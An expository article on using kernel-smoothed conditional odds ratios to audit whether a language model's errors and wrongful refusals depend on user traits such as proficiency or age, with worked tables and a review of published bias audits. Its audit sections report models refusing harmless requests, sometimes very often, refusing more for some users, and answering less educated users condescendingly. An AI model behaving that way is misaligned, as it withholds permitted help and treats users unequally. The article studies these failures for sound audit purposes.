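# Kernel-smoothed conditional odds ratios for auditing whether a model's errors and refusals depend on its users

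## The audit question and the statistics it needs

A conditional odds ratio compares the odds of an event between two groups of people who share the same value of a third characteristic, such as age. Kernel smoothing estimates that ratio across the values of the characteristic, producing a curve instead of the single number a conventional analysis gives. Statisticians developed the combination around 2010 to analyze tables of counts. An auditor of an AI system can use the curve to examine whether one group gets more errors or wrongful refusals than another among users of similar age or language proficiency, and whether the difference changes as age or proficiency rises.

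In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested three language models of the time and found that undesirable behaviour, including refusals, was more frequent for users with lower English proficiency, with less education, or from outside the United States. These traits probably overlap. If users from abroad write less fluent English on average, a gap by country may be partly a gap by language, and comparing users from different countries who write equally good English helps to separate the two. The gap by country might also be wide among less fluent users and absent among fluent ones, which an overall figure would hide.

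The *group* is the binary attribute of the user, with values A and B in the examples, whose association with failure the auditor wants to know. A *failure* is the binary outcome under audit, either an error or a *wrongful refusal*, meaning a refusal of a request that the model should have answered. Other refusals are excluded because including them can mislead. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), raw refusal rates misrepresented demographic differences because the groups appeared with different frequency among toxic and benign prompts. Someone also has to decide whether borderline responses count as refusals. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) counts a pedantic request for clarification that stalls the task as a "soft refusal". The *covariate*, x, is a continuous characteristic of the user along which the association may vary, such as age in years or a language test score.

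### The two-by-two table

In an invented example that ignores the covariate, 4,000 users in each group send one benign request apiece, and the model wrongly refuses 80 requests from group B and 40 from group A. The counts of refused and answered requests in each group make up the four cells an auditor needs for a first comparison.

| | Wrongly refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B | 80 | 3,920 | 4,000 |
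| Group A | 40 | 3,960 | 4,000 |

The *risk* of failure is the share of a group's requests that fail: 2% in B and 1% in A. Subtracting one from the other gives the *risk difference*, one percentage point, and dividing gives the *risk ratio*, 2. The *odds* set the failures against the non-failures instead of against the total, so they are 80/3,920 = 0.0204 in B and 40/3,960 = 0.0101 in A. The *odds ratio* (OR) is the odds in B divided by the odds in A:

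OR = (80 × 3,960) / (3,920 × 40) = 2.02

An odds ratio of 1 means that the groups fare equally. Above 1, group B is worse off; below 1, group A is.

When failures are rare, the odds ratio and the risk ratio are nearly equal, as they are here. When failures are common, the two differ more. If the model gave wrong answers to 60% of B's questions and 40% of A's, the risk ratio would be 1.5 and the odds ratio 2.25. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for reviews of medical trials, warn that readers who mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio overestimate the effect, especially where risks exceed about 20%. Error rates on hard questions can easily be that high, though rates of wrongful refusal seldom are. Neither ratio shows how many people a gap affects. An increase from 1% to 2% has the same risk ratio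 as an increase from 10% to 20%, but the risk differences are 1 and 10 percentage points. A report of an odds ratio should therefore give the two risks beside it.

One compensating advantage of the odds ratio is that it carries the same information whether the auditor counts failures or successes. Counting answered requests instead of refusals turns 2.02 into its reciprocal, 0.495. The risk ratio for being answered, however, is 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99, and a reader who saw only that number would hardly guess that one group is refused twice as often as the other.

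Most of the calculation uses the natural logarithm of the odds ratio because ratios are not symmetric around 1. A halving (0.5) and a doubling (2) are opposites, but their average is 1.25 rather than 1, as Higgins and colleagues point out. Their natural logarithms, −0.69 and 0.69, average to 0. The *log odds ratio* is 0 when the groups fare equally, positive when B is worse off and negative when A is. In the example it is 0.703.

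### How precise the odds ratio is

Another sample of 8,000 users would produce somewhat different counts. The *standard error* measures how much an estimate would typically vary between such samples. For the log odds ratio, it is approximately the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four cell counts.

SE = √(1/80 + 1/3,920 + 1/40 + 1/3,960) = √0.0380 = 0.195

A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a procedure that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. On the log scale, it extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from 0.321 to 1.085. Converted back to an odds ratio, the interval is 1.38 to 2.96. It excludes 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation of the gap. The size of the gap is still quite uncertain, since the odds of a wrongful refusal in group B could be less than one and a half times those in group A, or nearly three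 times. The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, which is why the example allows only one per user.

The number of refusals limits the precision of a refusal audit. The two refusal cells contribute 0.0125 and 0.0250 to the sum under the root, and the two answered cells contribute about 0.00025 each. The 120 refusals therefore account for 98.7% of the squared standard error, and the 7,880 answered requests for the remaining 1.3%. If an auditor discarded 90% of the answered requests at random, keeping 392 in B and 396 in A, the standard error would rise only from 0.195 to 0.206. The odds ratio would stay at 2.02, because reducing both answered cells by the same factor leaves their ratio unchanged, but the risk ratio would drop to 1.85.

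*Overstating the evidence*, a paper on mistakes in meta-analysis, reports that for a given total N, the squared standard error is at least 16/N, a minimum reached when each cell holds a quarter of the observations. An even split of 421 requests over the four cells would therefore give a squared standard error of 0.0380, the same value that the invented audit needed 8,000 requests to reach.

In real data, a single small cell can make an odds ratio imprecise. Hui and Geenens (2012), in *A Nonparametric Measure of Local Association for two-way Contingency Tables*, analyse 200 intensive-care patients, of whom 38 out of 147 emergency admissions and 2 out of 53 elective admissions died. The odds ratio for death is 8.89, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.06 to 38.29. The two elective deaths account for 90% of the squared standard error of the log odds ratio. If one more elective patient had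 died, the odds ratio would have been 5.81.

Some refusal audits have even fewer refusals to analyze. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of models on medical questions in nine languages, the explicit refusal rate ranged from zero for one model to 0.44% for another, or about 16 of 3,600 responses. When a cell is empty, the odds ratio is zero, infinite or undefined, and the formula for its standard error can't be used. The usual fix is to add one half to every cell, and Hui and Geenens use a version of this fix when estimating a curve.

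### The odds ratio at one value of the covariate

Now bring the covariate back. Imagine a separate two-by-two table for users whose covariate equals x exactly, say users aged 70, in a population large enough to fill it. Four probabilities, which add up to 1, describe that table:

- p₁₁(x), that a user with covariate x is in group B and meets a failure
- p₁₂(x), that the user is in group B and meets no failure
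- p₂₁(x), that the user is in group A and meets a failure
- p₂₂(x), that the user is in group A and meets no failure

The *conditional odds ratio* is the ordinary odds ratio of this table:

OR(x) = [p₁₁(x) × p₂₂(x)] / [p₁₂(x) × p₂₁(x)]

Suppose that 30% of users aged 70 belong to group B, and that the model fails 4% of them but only 1% of the group A users of that age. The four probabilities are then 0.012, 0.288, 0.007 and 0.693, and OR(70) is 4.125. Dividing the odds 0.04/0.96 by the odds 0.01/0.99 gives the same result. The groups' shares cancel out, so OR(x) cannot change with age merely because group B is a larger share of older users than of younger ones.

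OR(x) = 1 means that group and failure are not associated at x, so users with that covariate value have the same risk of failure regardless of group. The association can still vary across the range. If OR(x) is above 1 at one end and below 1 at the other, log OR(x) changes sign and different groups are worse off in different regions. A value other than 1 does not show that group membership causes failures, because users of the same age can still differ in what they ask and how they phrase it.

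Guo, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Source Causal Inference Using Control Variates*, prove that the conditional odds ratio, OR(x), is also unchanged when observations enter the sample with a probability that depends only on their outcome. An auditor can therefore keep every failure and only a fraction of the successes, as long as the fraction is the same for both groups and at every value of the covariate.

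### Kernel smoothing and the bootstrap

In any actual sample, the table at x is nearly empty. Few users are exactly 70, and perhaps none of them met a failure. Kernel smoothing estimates the table using users with nearby values of x. To estimate the probability of a cell at age 70, it takes a weighted average over the observed users, with the most weight on those aged 70, a little less on those aged 68 or 72, and almost none or none on those far from 70. Repeating this at each age gives a smooth curve. The *bandwidth* sets how fast the weights fall with distance from x. A wide bandwidth steadies the curve but averages away real changes, while a narrow one makes the curve follow random variation in the sample. The method assumes only that the curve is fairly smooth, whereas a standard logistic regression with an interaction term forces the log odds ratio to be a straight line in x.

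Borrowing data from neighbours adds no failures, so the odds ratio is still imprecise where a neighbourhood contains few of them. If a neighbourhood held a tenth of the users in the refusal table above, equally weighted and with the same risks, it would contain 8 refusals in group B and 4 in group A. The odds ratio would still be 2.02, but its interval would run from 0.60 to 6.76, and an auditor could no longer tell which group had the higher risk of refusal.

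The *bootstrap* measures uncertainty by resampling. In its simplest form, a computer draws users at random from the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new sample of the original size. Some users appear more than once and others not at all. The computer then recalculates the estimate, here the entire curve, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The spread of the recalculated estimates approximates the spread that fresh samples of real users would show, and is used to construct confidence intervals. The same procedure works for many statistics whose standard errors have no convenient formula. But resampling can't produce outcomes that are missing from the original sample. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, some models refused all 100 prompts in a language. All 10,000 resamples therefore gave a refusal rate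 of 100%, and the bootstrap interval shrank to a point. Similarly, a sample with no refusals would make it look certain that the rate is zero.

### Where the method comes from

The method comes from the statistical literature on *contingency tables*, which count people by two or more categories at once. Geenens and Simar (2010), in *Nonparametric tests for conditional independence in two-way contingency tables*, used kernel estimates of the cell probabilities to test whether two categorical variables are independent once other characteristics are taken into account. Hui and Geenens turned the same estimates into a curve for OR(x), and Chen, Shi and Gao (2011), in *Nonparametric estimation of the log odds ratio for sparse data*, independently developed their own kernel estimators. A closely related method in educational testing, from Hladká and Martinková's *A novel nonparametric framework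 for DIF detection using kernel-smoothed item response curves* (2025), compares two groups' smoothed chances of answering a test question correctly at equal ability, but it uses the difference between the chances instead of odds. In machine learning, Guo and colleagues propose the kernel-smoothed OR(x) as a tool for combining data sets in causal inference.

As of December 2026, no published audit of an AI system appears to have used kernel-smoothed conditional odds ratios. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) is probably the nearest. It calculates odds ratios within three bands of refusal ability, without smoothing, and compares groups of model developers rather than users. The case for using the method in AI audits is therefore inferred from its performance elsewhere, under considerably different conditions. Hui and Geenens tested their estimator in simulations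 where both the groups and the outcomes split roughly half and half. Estimation is much harder when the outcome is wrongful refusal at a rate of 1 or 2%.

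## What audits of AI systems measure now

Published audits of language models differ in whose traits they vary. In some, the trait belongs to the user, who may tell the model that he is Black or write in a dialect from which the model can infer it. In others, the trait belongs to someone the user asks about, such as a loan applicant aged 70. Results from one situation do not carry over to another. A model could serve old and young bank clerks equally well and still recommend that they approve fewer loans for older applicants.

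### Traits that users state

Poole-Dayan and colleagues placed a short biography of an imaginary user before each of 1,817 multiple-choice questions, 817 on common misconceptions and 1,000 on science. Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, refused almost 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated user who was not a native English speaker, and 3.61% when there was no biography, an odds ratio of about 3.3. Refusals did not increase for GPT-4 (0.03% with that kind of biography, 0.19% without one) or Llama 3 (1.83% with, 1.95% without). Because the baseline has no biography, the odds ratio for Claude mixes the effect of the user's background with the effect of mentioning any background.

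When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's replies to less educated users and in under 1% of its replies to highly educated ones. An audit that records only whether the model refused would miss this difference.

Two newer models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, took a related test in *Dialect vs Demographics*, published in April 2026. Each had to complete 2,201 sentence fragments from Wikipedia, on gender, race, religion or politics, under six conditions, which makes 13,206 responses per model. In three conditions the user announced that he was a Black, White or Singaporean man and a sales executive. In the other three there was no biography, and the instruction was in African American Vernacular English, standard English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Qwen never refused. Gemma often did:

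| Identity | Refusals when the user states it | Refusals when only the language suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 637 (28.9%) | 119 (5.4%) |
| White | 455 (20.7%) | 100 (4.5%) |
| Singaporean | 414 (18.8%) | 18 (0.8%) |

The prompts from self-described Black and White users differed in a single word. The refusal counts give an odds ratio of 1.56 between the two groups, while the study's own analysis gives 8.01 (95% confidence interval 3.98 to 16.11). The study used a *logistic regression*, which models the log odds of refusal as a sum of terms for the user's race, the topic and so on. It also has a term for each fragment, because some fragments are refused more often than others, whoever submits them. Its odds ratio therefore compares a Black and a White user who submit the same fragment about gender. Without the fragment terms, the regression gives 1.71.

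The two figures differ so much because the fragments vary widely in how likely Gemma is to refuse them. The regression puts the standard deviation of their log odds of refusal at about 10, so a fragment one standard deviation above the average has odds of refusal about 22,000 times as high. Most fragments are therefore almost certain to be either completed or refused, and the user's race can change the outcome only for those in between. Gemma refused 706 fragments under some conditions and completed them under others, while the outcome never changed for the rest. Pooling all the fragments moves the odds ratio toward 1. Both figures are legitimate, but the larger one is probably less reliable because it depends on the standard deviation, which the regression had to estimate from six responses per fragment.

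The regression also has *interaction terms*, which multiply the odds ratio when the topic or the condition changes. The terms for politics, race and religion are 0.95, 0.56 and 1.36. None differs clearly from 1, but the intervals are wide enough that the gap between Black and White users could halve or double from one topic to another. The term for the dialect condition, in which users do not state their identity, is 0.23, which lowers the odds ratio from 8.01 to 1.84. Among the methods in current audits, interaction terms come closest to testing whether a gap changes with a covariate, but these terms compare categories rather than points along a scale.

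Of Gemma's 1,743 refusals, 1,705 were soft, mostly requests for the full prompt or for more context. Such a request may be reasonable when the prompt is a fragment like "Anarchism in Egypt refers both to the historical". The study argues that a real need for context would arise equally often for every identity, since the fragments were the same. That supports the comparison between Black and White users, but it does not make every soft refusal wrongful. Gemma refused outright 7 times when the user's stated identity was Black and 15 times when it was White. The odds ratio for these refusals is 0.47, in the opposite direction, but 22 refusals are too few to distinguish it from 1 (the interval runs from 0.19 to 1.14).

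### Traits that a model infers

Gemma refused far less often when users did not state their identity. Leaving out the biography probably lowered the rate, since standard English without one had a refusal rate of 4.5%, slightly below the 5.4% for African American Vernacular English. This explanation is simpler than the one in *Dialect vs Demographics*, which attributes the drop to the dialects and calls it a "dialect jailbreak". Only Singlish had a refusal rate well below that of standard English.

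Even the result for Singlish is hard to interpret. Each dialect condition used one instruction, which the researchers drafted with the help of a language model and checked against linguistic descriptions. Any peculiarity of that sentence would affect all 2,201 responses. Most refusals were requests for the full prompt, so an instruction that happened to make the task clearer would reduce refusals in any dialect. The fragments stayed in standard English. An auditor would need many texts from real speakers to learn how a model treats people who write in a dialect. If the covariate is language proficiency, the texts would also have to cover the whole range of proficiency.

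### Traits of the people a request concerns

Much of the evidence on age comes from requests about people other than the user. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Claude 2.0 to make 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a visa, where "yes" always favoured the person. They used every combination of nine ages from 20 to 100, three genders and five races, for 9,450 prompts, and analysed the log odds of the model answering "yes". Claude favoured women and non-binary people over men and people of other races over white people, and it disfavoured older people. The effects of race and non-binary gender were smaller when a name suggested these traits than when the prompt stated them.

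Later models show a similar pattern. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, adapted the 70 decisions in English and Dutch and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with 151,200 prompts. Both models favoured women, younger people and African Americans. Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, put the original prompts to six *decision models*, language models that return a probability for each option so that software can act on the answer. Five of the six gave women higher odds of a favourable answer than men, with odds ratios of 1.05 to 1.11 (0.05 to 0.10 on the log scale). Swapping a man for a woman changed the top answer in only 34 to 110 of 3,150 pairs, depending on the model. One model, Jev, changed its top answer to 135 of 9,450 requests when Havinga sent them again, so some of its changes between men and women are noise.

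Refusals can also depend on the person a request targets. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) inserted the names of 41 demographic groups into 800 requests for harmful text, such as an essay arguing that Canadians should not have important jobs in technology. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. All three refused more often when the target was Mexicans, Jews or Muslims than when it was Americans or Taoists. Gemini and Llama also refused more often for transgender people than for men, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender (p = 0.087). The paper's p-values come from chi-square tests, which check whether response rates differ between groups by more than chance would explain but do not measure how large the difference is.

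The requests were harmful, so complying with them was the failure, and the groups with the highest refusal rates were the best protected. An auditor who coded every refusal as a failure would get the direction of the gap between groups backwards.

*VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) tested six vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, on pictures of people from five ethnic groups. For each group, it paired ten images with ten prompts and ran each pair ten times, which gave 1,000 responses per model. Four models refused at most 2.2% of these queries. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of queries about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of queries about Asian people and 49.1% of those about Middle Eastern people. For both models, the odds ratio between the two groups is about 1.9.

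The abstract of *VISTA* describes refusal rates as varying from 0 to 65% across groups, but most of that range reflects differences between models. Within Qwen2-VL and Phi-3.5-Vision, the gaps between groups are about 15 percentage points. These estimates are less precise than 1,000 responses would suggest, because each group's responses come from ten images, but the gaps persisted when Liao and colleagues repeated the test with real photographs. Some of the refusals may be right, since certain prompts invited the model to judge character from appearance, although refusal rates also differed between groups for prompts about visible features.

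Persona prompts are easily mistaken for statements about the user. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked models how, for example, a Muslim person or a woman would label a text. The model has to predict an imagined person's judgement without knowing who the user is. The study covered 15 personas, 16 open models and three tasks, with 127,010 prompts per model. Its logistic regression coefficients are 2.62 for a Black persona, 2.18 for a White one and 0.06 for a man. The odds ratio for the Black persona is therefore 1.55 relative to the White persona and 12.9 relative to the man.

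The choice of model and task mattered more than the persona, but the persona's effect also varied by model. Llama models refused most often for Black and White personas, while Qwen1.5-32B refused most often for non-binary and transgender ones. The regression averages over these differences because it gives each persona one coefficient for all 16 models.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

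The number of refusals available to an audit depends mainly on the model. When Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues asked models to rate how offensive a text was, Llama 2 13B refused 87.36% of the time. The rate was 23.45% for Llama 3 8B, 6.12% for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.10% for Llama 3.2 3B. For Google's Gemma models, the rate rose from 0.19% for Gemma 7B to 13.18% for Gemma 2 9B, so an auditor cannot assume that a newer version refuses less.

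Qwen2.5-32B never refused on any of the three tasks. Its regression coefficient relative to Llama 2 13B is −19.34, an odds ratio of about four in a billion. The estimate is this extreme only because the model never refused, and more data of the same kind would not make it informative.

The refusal rate determines how many requests an audit needs. The invented audit in the previous section had 120 refusals. Collecting that many takes about 5,500 requests at a refusal rate of 2.2%, the upper limit for the four compliant models in *VISTA*. It takes about 27,000 at 0.44%, the highest rate in the HealMed test of medical questions, and 120,000 at 0.10%, the rate for Llama 3.2 3B. Those 120 refusals would have to cover the whole range of the covariate. None of these rates comes from a frontier model of late 2026, and refusal rates vary with the task, so an auditor should run a pilot on the system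 being audited before choosing a sample size.

### How audits treat continuous traits

Age, income and language proficiency are continuous, but few audits treat them that way. One common practice is to split each trait into two groups at a threshold. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro et al., 2025) describes doing this with age or income, using a threshold such as 40 years for age. A 41-year-old is then grouped with a 90-year-old but not with a 39-year-old. Other studies use several categories, fit a straight line or leave the trait out.

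| Study | Trait | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Education, English proficiency | Two levels each |
| Lafargue and colleagues | Age, income | Cut at a threshold |
| Huijzer and Chen | Age | Three values: 25, 45 and 65 |
| Tamkin and colleagues | Age | One linear term on the log-odds scale |
| Havinga | Age | A constant change in log odds per decade |
| Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues | Age | Left out |

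A linear age term assumes that every decade changes the log odds by the same amount. In Havinga's results for the decision model granite-switch, that amount is −0.040, or −0.32 between the ages of 20 and 100. Huijzer and Chen instead used three age categories, which allow the change to be uneven. When the English prompts stated gender and background, GPT-4o's log odds of a yes were 0.235 higher for people aged 25 than for people aged 65, and 0.045 higher for people aged 45. A straight line would put the value for age 45 at 0.118, so most of the change fell between 25 and 45. When the prompts only suggested gender and background through names, the values were 0.248 for age 25 and 0.223 for age 45. A line would put the latter at 0.124, so most of the change fell between 45 and 65. Some of this unevenness could be chance, but a linear term would have hidden it.

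Even a perfect curve for age would not show whether the gap between two *groups* changes with age, which is the question behind OR(x). Tamkin and colleagues' regression adds separate effects for age, gender and race, so the estimated gap between men and women is the same at every age. Havinga compares men and women of the same age and race, then averages over the ages. But the data contain 350 such pairs per model at each of the nine ages, enough to plot the gap against age without smoothing. This is possible because the researchers chose the ages, whereas real users are spread too thinly across ages to plot the gap this way.

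*Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024) measures whether a model's outputs depend on group membership among people who share a legitimate characteristic, such as income. It calculates a distance between the two groups' outputs at each level of income, then combines these distances into one number. For a yes-or-no output, the distance is the absolute difference between the groups' rates of "yes" outputs.

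The calculation needs people from both groups at each level. With a continuous characteristic, Ghassemi and colleagues write, "the empirical common support in any finite sample will be empty". If nobody in one group has exactly the same income as anybody in the other, for example, the groups cannot be compared at any level. They therefore require bins, and consider this only a minor limitation because users can choose bins to suit the problem. They also sketch a "smooth" definition that would require some degree of parity across different levels as well as within each one, but leave it to later work.

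Because distances are never negative, combining them can give the same number whether a gap always hurts group B or hurts B at low incomes and A at high incomes. The combined number also depends on the weight given to each level. Weighting by the whole population can hide a disparity that mainly affects a small group, so Ghassemi and colleagues also consider giving both groups equal influence or giving every level the same weight.

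### A kernel-weighted disparity

A protocol from November 2026 avoids bins by using kernel weights to decide who is comparable. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, designed it for decisions about people in different places, such as decisions about credit. The auditor first estimates, for each person i, the probability πᵢ that a resident of that person's location belongs to the protected group. The auditor also removes the influence of location from the features that legitimately bear on the decision, which the protocol calls merit. Each person then forms pairs with those closest in merit, and the pair i, j receives the weight

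wᵢⱼ = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2h²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two people in merit, and h is the bandwidth, equal to the median distance over all pairs. A pair at distance h has a weight of 0.61, and a pair at distance 2h a weight of 0.14. The disparity is

T = Σ wᵢⱼ |πᵢ − πⱼ| Δᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ

where Δᵢⱼ is 1 if the person in the location with the higher π has the adverse outcome and the other person does not, and 0 otherwise. The auditor repeats the calculation over many plausible values of the estimated quantities, to show how uncertain T is.

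The weights resemble those of a kernel-smoothed odds ratio, but here they match people at every level of merit and the sums run over all the pairs, so T is one number for the whole population. It does not show whether the disparity affects people with low merit, high merit or both. An auditor could presumably restrict the sums to pairs near a chosen level and trace a curve, but the protocol does not include that step.

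T also has no fixed value that indicates fairness. If two comparable people each have an independent 10% risk of an adverse outcome, there is a 9% chance that only the person in the more protected location will experience it. A fair system therefore has a T above zero, by an amount that depends on who lives where. Jafta and colleagues tested this on simulated cities of 800 residents. A threshold from another population flagged up to 21.0% of fair systems, when the intended rate was 5%. Simulating fair outcomes for the audited city itself brought the rate to between 3.4% and 6.2%, but the audit then detected only 22.4% of unfair systems, compared with 27.4% under a borrowed threshold. By contrast, an odds ratio of 1 means no association in any population.

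The protocol also requires the regulator to declare, before anyone examines the outcomes, who counts as comparable and how much regional variation a fair system may show. Otherwise someone could adjust these choices until the audit gave the desired verdict. An auditor who estimates OR(x) has similar freedom in choosing the covariate and bandwidth, so it would be sensible to fix the covariate and the rule for choosing the bandwidth in advance too.

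## What a single average can hide

Most of the audits described so far produce one number for each pair of groups. An odds ratio for the whole sample can differ from the odds ratio at a particular age or level of proficiency because gaps in opposite directions cancel, because one group is older or less fluent than the other, or because odds ratios do not average the way risks do. Even an auditor with a separate odds ratio for every age can misread the trend, since a gap that grows with age on one scale may shrink on another.

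### Opposite gaps that cancel

Suppose that 10,000 users in each group send one benign request apiece, and the auditor sorts them into three bands of language proficiency.

| Proficiency | Requests per group | Refusals in A | Refusals in B | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,000 | 40 (1%) | 80 (2%) | 2.02 |
| Middle | 2,000 | 30 (1.5%) | 30 (1.5%) | 1 |
| High | 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 40 (1%) | 0.495 |
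| All | 10,000 | 150 (1.5%) | 150 (1.5%) | 1 |

The low band has the same 40 and 80 refusals as the table in the first section, and these counts are reversed in the high band, so group B is worse off among the least fluent users and group A among the most fluent. The *marginal odds ratio*, calculated from a single table of the whole sample without the covariate, is exactly 1. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.80 to 1.26, so an auditor would probably report that the groups fare about equally. A larger sample would only narrow the interval around 1.

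Splitting the sample into bands does not help if the auditor then averages over them. The usual average is the *Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio*, a weighted average of the odds ratios in separate strata:

OR_MH = Σ(f_B × s_A / n) / Σ(s_B × f_A / n)

Here f and s are the numbers of failures and successes in the group that the subscript names, n is the number of requests in the band, and the sums run over the bands. The low band adds 80 × 3,960 / 8,000 = 39.6 to the numerator and 3,920 × 40 / 8,000 = 19.6 to the denominator. The high band adds 19.6 to the numerator and 39.6 to the denominator, and the middle band adds 14.775 to each. Both sums come to 73.975, so the ratio is again exactly 1. Tests that use this average can therefore miss an association that changes direction between bands. *Multiscale Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel Scanning for Conditional Dependency* (Kang, Mao and Ma, 2026) proves that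 such a test will detect an association if the sample is large enough, provided the association never changes direction.

The cancellation is exact because the low and high bands are the same size. If each group had 6,000 users in the low band and 2,000 in each of the others, and the refusal rates stayed the same, the marginal odds ratio would be 1.31. Two auditors could therefore disagree about the same model only because they sampled different users.

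A developer could even make gaps cancel on purpose. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes *fairness gerrymandering*, where a classifier looks fair on every group in a list but treats subgroups within those groups very differently. Kearns and colleagues formalized the problem in 2018. It can also arise unintentionally, because common algorithms for making classifiers fairer often equalize the listed groups but leave large gaps between their intersections.

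Averaging over kinds of question can also hide an effect. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined whether training a language model to be less biased about one trait makes it more biased about others. It found no such effect across all questions combined, but on ambiguous questions, bias worsened significantly for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability. Ambiguity is a property of the question rather than of the user, so this result does not show that a gap between users changes with their age or fluency.

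### Groups with different covariate distributions

In the next example, the model treats equally fluent users the same. It refuses 4% of requests in the low-fluency band and 1% in the high-fluency band, regardless of the user's group.

| Proficiency | Refusals in A | Refusals in B | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 of 2,000 (4%) | 320 of 8,000 (4%) | 1 |
| High | 80 of 8,000 (1%) | 20 of 2,000 (1%) | 1 |
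| All | 160 of 10,000 (1.6%) | 340 of 10,000 (3.4%) | 2.16 |

The marginal odds ratio is 2.16 because most of group B is in the band where refusals are common. Proficiency is related to both the group and the failure, so it creates an association between them, which is called *confounding*. Confounding can even reverse a gap. If the model refused group B's requests slightly less often than the other group's in each band, at 3.2% in the low band and 0.8% in the high band, the odds ratio would be about 0.8 in each band but 1.72 overall.

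In *Simpson's paradox*, an association disappears or reverses when the data are split. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (2025) cites the best-known case, admissions to the University of California, Berkeley. The overall figures suggested bias against women, but this was because women more often applied to departments that rejected most applicants. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio deals well with this problem. It compares the groups within each band before averaging, so it is 1 in the table above.

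Much of the real evidence concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones, according to *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Adjusting for age, gender, number of prior offences and severity of the charge reduced the odds ratio to 1.72. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018) tested a rule that predicts an arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. Although the rule ignores race, it produced more false alarms among Black defendants and more missed reoffenders among White ones, as COMPAS does, because the Black defendants in the data were younger.

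The marginal figure is still correct. In the invented example, group B does get more than twice as many wrongful refusals. If the model has no good reason to refuse less fluent users more often, comparing only equally fluent users leaves out a harm that falls mainly on group B. Whether proficiency is a fair basis for comparison is a matter of judgement and can't be calculated. Even equal performance across subgroups is an unreliable sign of fairness when the data are representative but reflect real-world disparities, as *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows.

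Wide bands also leave some confounding. If group B's users sit near the bottom of the low band and group A's near the top, the groups still differ in proficiency within the band. Kang and colleagues point out that combining tables can create an association that none of them has, or remove one that they all have. Narrower bands reduce the problem but contain fewer failures, and the auditor faces a similar compromise when choosing the bandwidth for kernel smoothing.

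### Non-collapsibility

In the next example, both groups have the same distribution of proficiency, half in the low band and half in the high band, so proficiency cannot confound the comparison. The failures are wrong answers to hard questions, and they are common.

| Proficiency | Error rate in A | Error rate in B | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10% | 50% | 40 points | 5 | 9 |
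| Low | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 1.8 | 9 |
| All | 30% | 70% | 40 points | 2.33 | 5.44 |

The odds ratio is 9 in both bands but 5.44 overall. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) calls a measure *collapsible* when its value for a population is a weighted average of its values in the strata. The risk difference and the risk ratio are both collapsible. For example, weighting the risk ratios of 5 and 1.8 by group A's error rates, 10 and 50, gives the overall risk ratio of 2.33. The odds ratio is not collapsible, because any weighted average of 9 and 9 is 9. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2016) proves that no general set of weights exists for the odds ratio.

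*Rothman diagrams* (2023) shows geometrically why the odds ratio for a whole sample can be closer to 1 than the odds ratio in every band. It plots each band as a point, with group A's risk on the horizontal axis and group B's on the vertical. When both groups have the same mix of bands, the point for the whole sample lies on the straight line between the bands' points. Points with the same risk difference, or the same risk ratio, also lie on a straight line, so the whole sample has that same difference or ratio. Points with the same odds ratio lie on a curve. A straight line between two of them passes closer to the diagonal where the groups' risks are equal, so the whole sample's odds ratio is closer to 1. In one of the paper's examples, the odds ratio is 1.537 both for people aged 18 to 64 and for older people, but 1.229 in a population split almost evenly between the two age groups.

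Non-collapsibility is separate from confounding, and balancing the groups does not remove it. *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for General Responses* (2021) illustrates it with a randomized experiment, where confounding is absent by design. The distortion grows with the spread of the risks. In *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022), the conditional odds ratio stays at 2.72 while the marginal one moves toward 1 as the baseline risks of the two halves of the population move apart. For the same reason, Gemma's odds ratio is 8.01 with the fragment terms and 1.71 without them. Non-collapsibility also means that adjusting for strong predictors tends to push an odds ratio away from 1, so confounding probably accounts for more of the raw gap in the COMPAS result than the fall from 2.6 to 1.72 suggests.

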